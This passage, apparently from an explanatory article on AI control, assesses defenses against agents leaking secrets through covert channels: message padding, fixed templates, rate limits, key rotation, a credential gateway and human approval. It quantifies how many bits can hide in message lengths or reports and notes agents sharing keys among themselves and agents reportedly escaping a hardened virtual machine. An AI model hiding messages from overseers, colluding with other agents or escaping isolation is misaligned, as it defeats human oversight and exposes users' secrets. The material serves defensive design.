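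The design also pads outgoing messages to hide their size, controls when they leave and requires them to follow a fixed template. If a message can have any of 1,024 lengths, its length alone can carry 10 bits. Rounding every message up to one of four lengths reduces this to 2 bits, but requires sending a lot of meaningless padding. Templates can remove much more hidden capacity, because a form with a few fixed options leaves little room to hide a message in its wording. They suit an agent that reports whether a test passed, but an agent that has to explain an unexpected fault would need a free-text box, which would bring back most of the hidden capacity.

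Rate limits are the simplest defense to apply. If an agent can hide 4 bits in each report and may send one report an hour, leaking a 256-bit key takes 64 hours. But an agent that fixes software may need to send hundreds of commands an hour, and a limit low enough to protect a key would stop the work. Developers can instead change keys often. If an agent leaks one bit a second and the key expires after a minute, less than a quarter of a 256-bit key can leak before it becomes useless. Changing keys doesn't protect files that someone copied while an old key was in use, and it doesn't stop agents from using the channel to share a key of their own.

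*AgenticOS* keeps passwords and keys in a gateway outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't leak them. The gateway uses them on the agent's behalf. When the agent asks to fetch a document or send a message, a separate layer checks that the task allows it before the gateway carries out the request. This protects small secrets better than a speed limit does, but the agent can perform only the actions built into the system. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the isolation around the agent is reliable, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a virtual machine that its designers had hardened against escape.

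None of these measures reliably stops an agent from sending a single hidden bit. To guard against such a signal, a developer has to control what the receiving agent can do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments or data deletion. The signal can still prompt the agent to attempt one of these actions, but the action needs approval. If an agent makes 50 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, someone spends 100 minutes a day reviewing that agent's requests.
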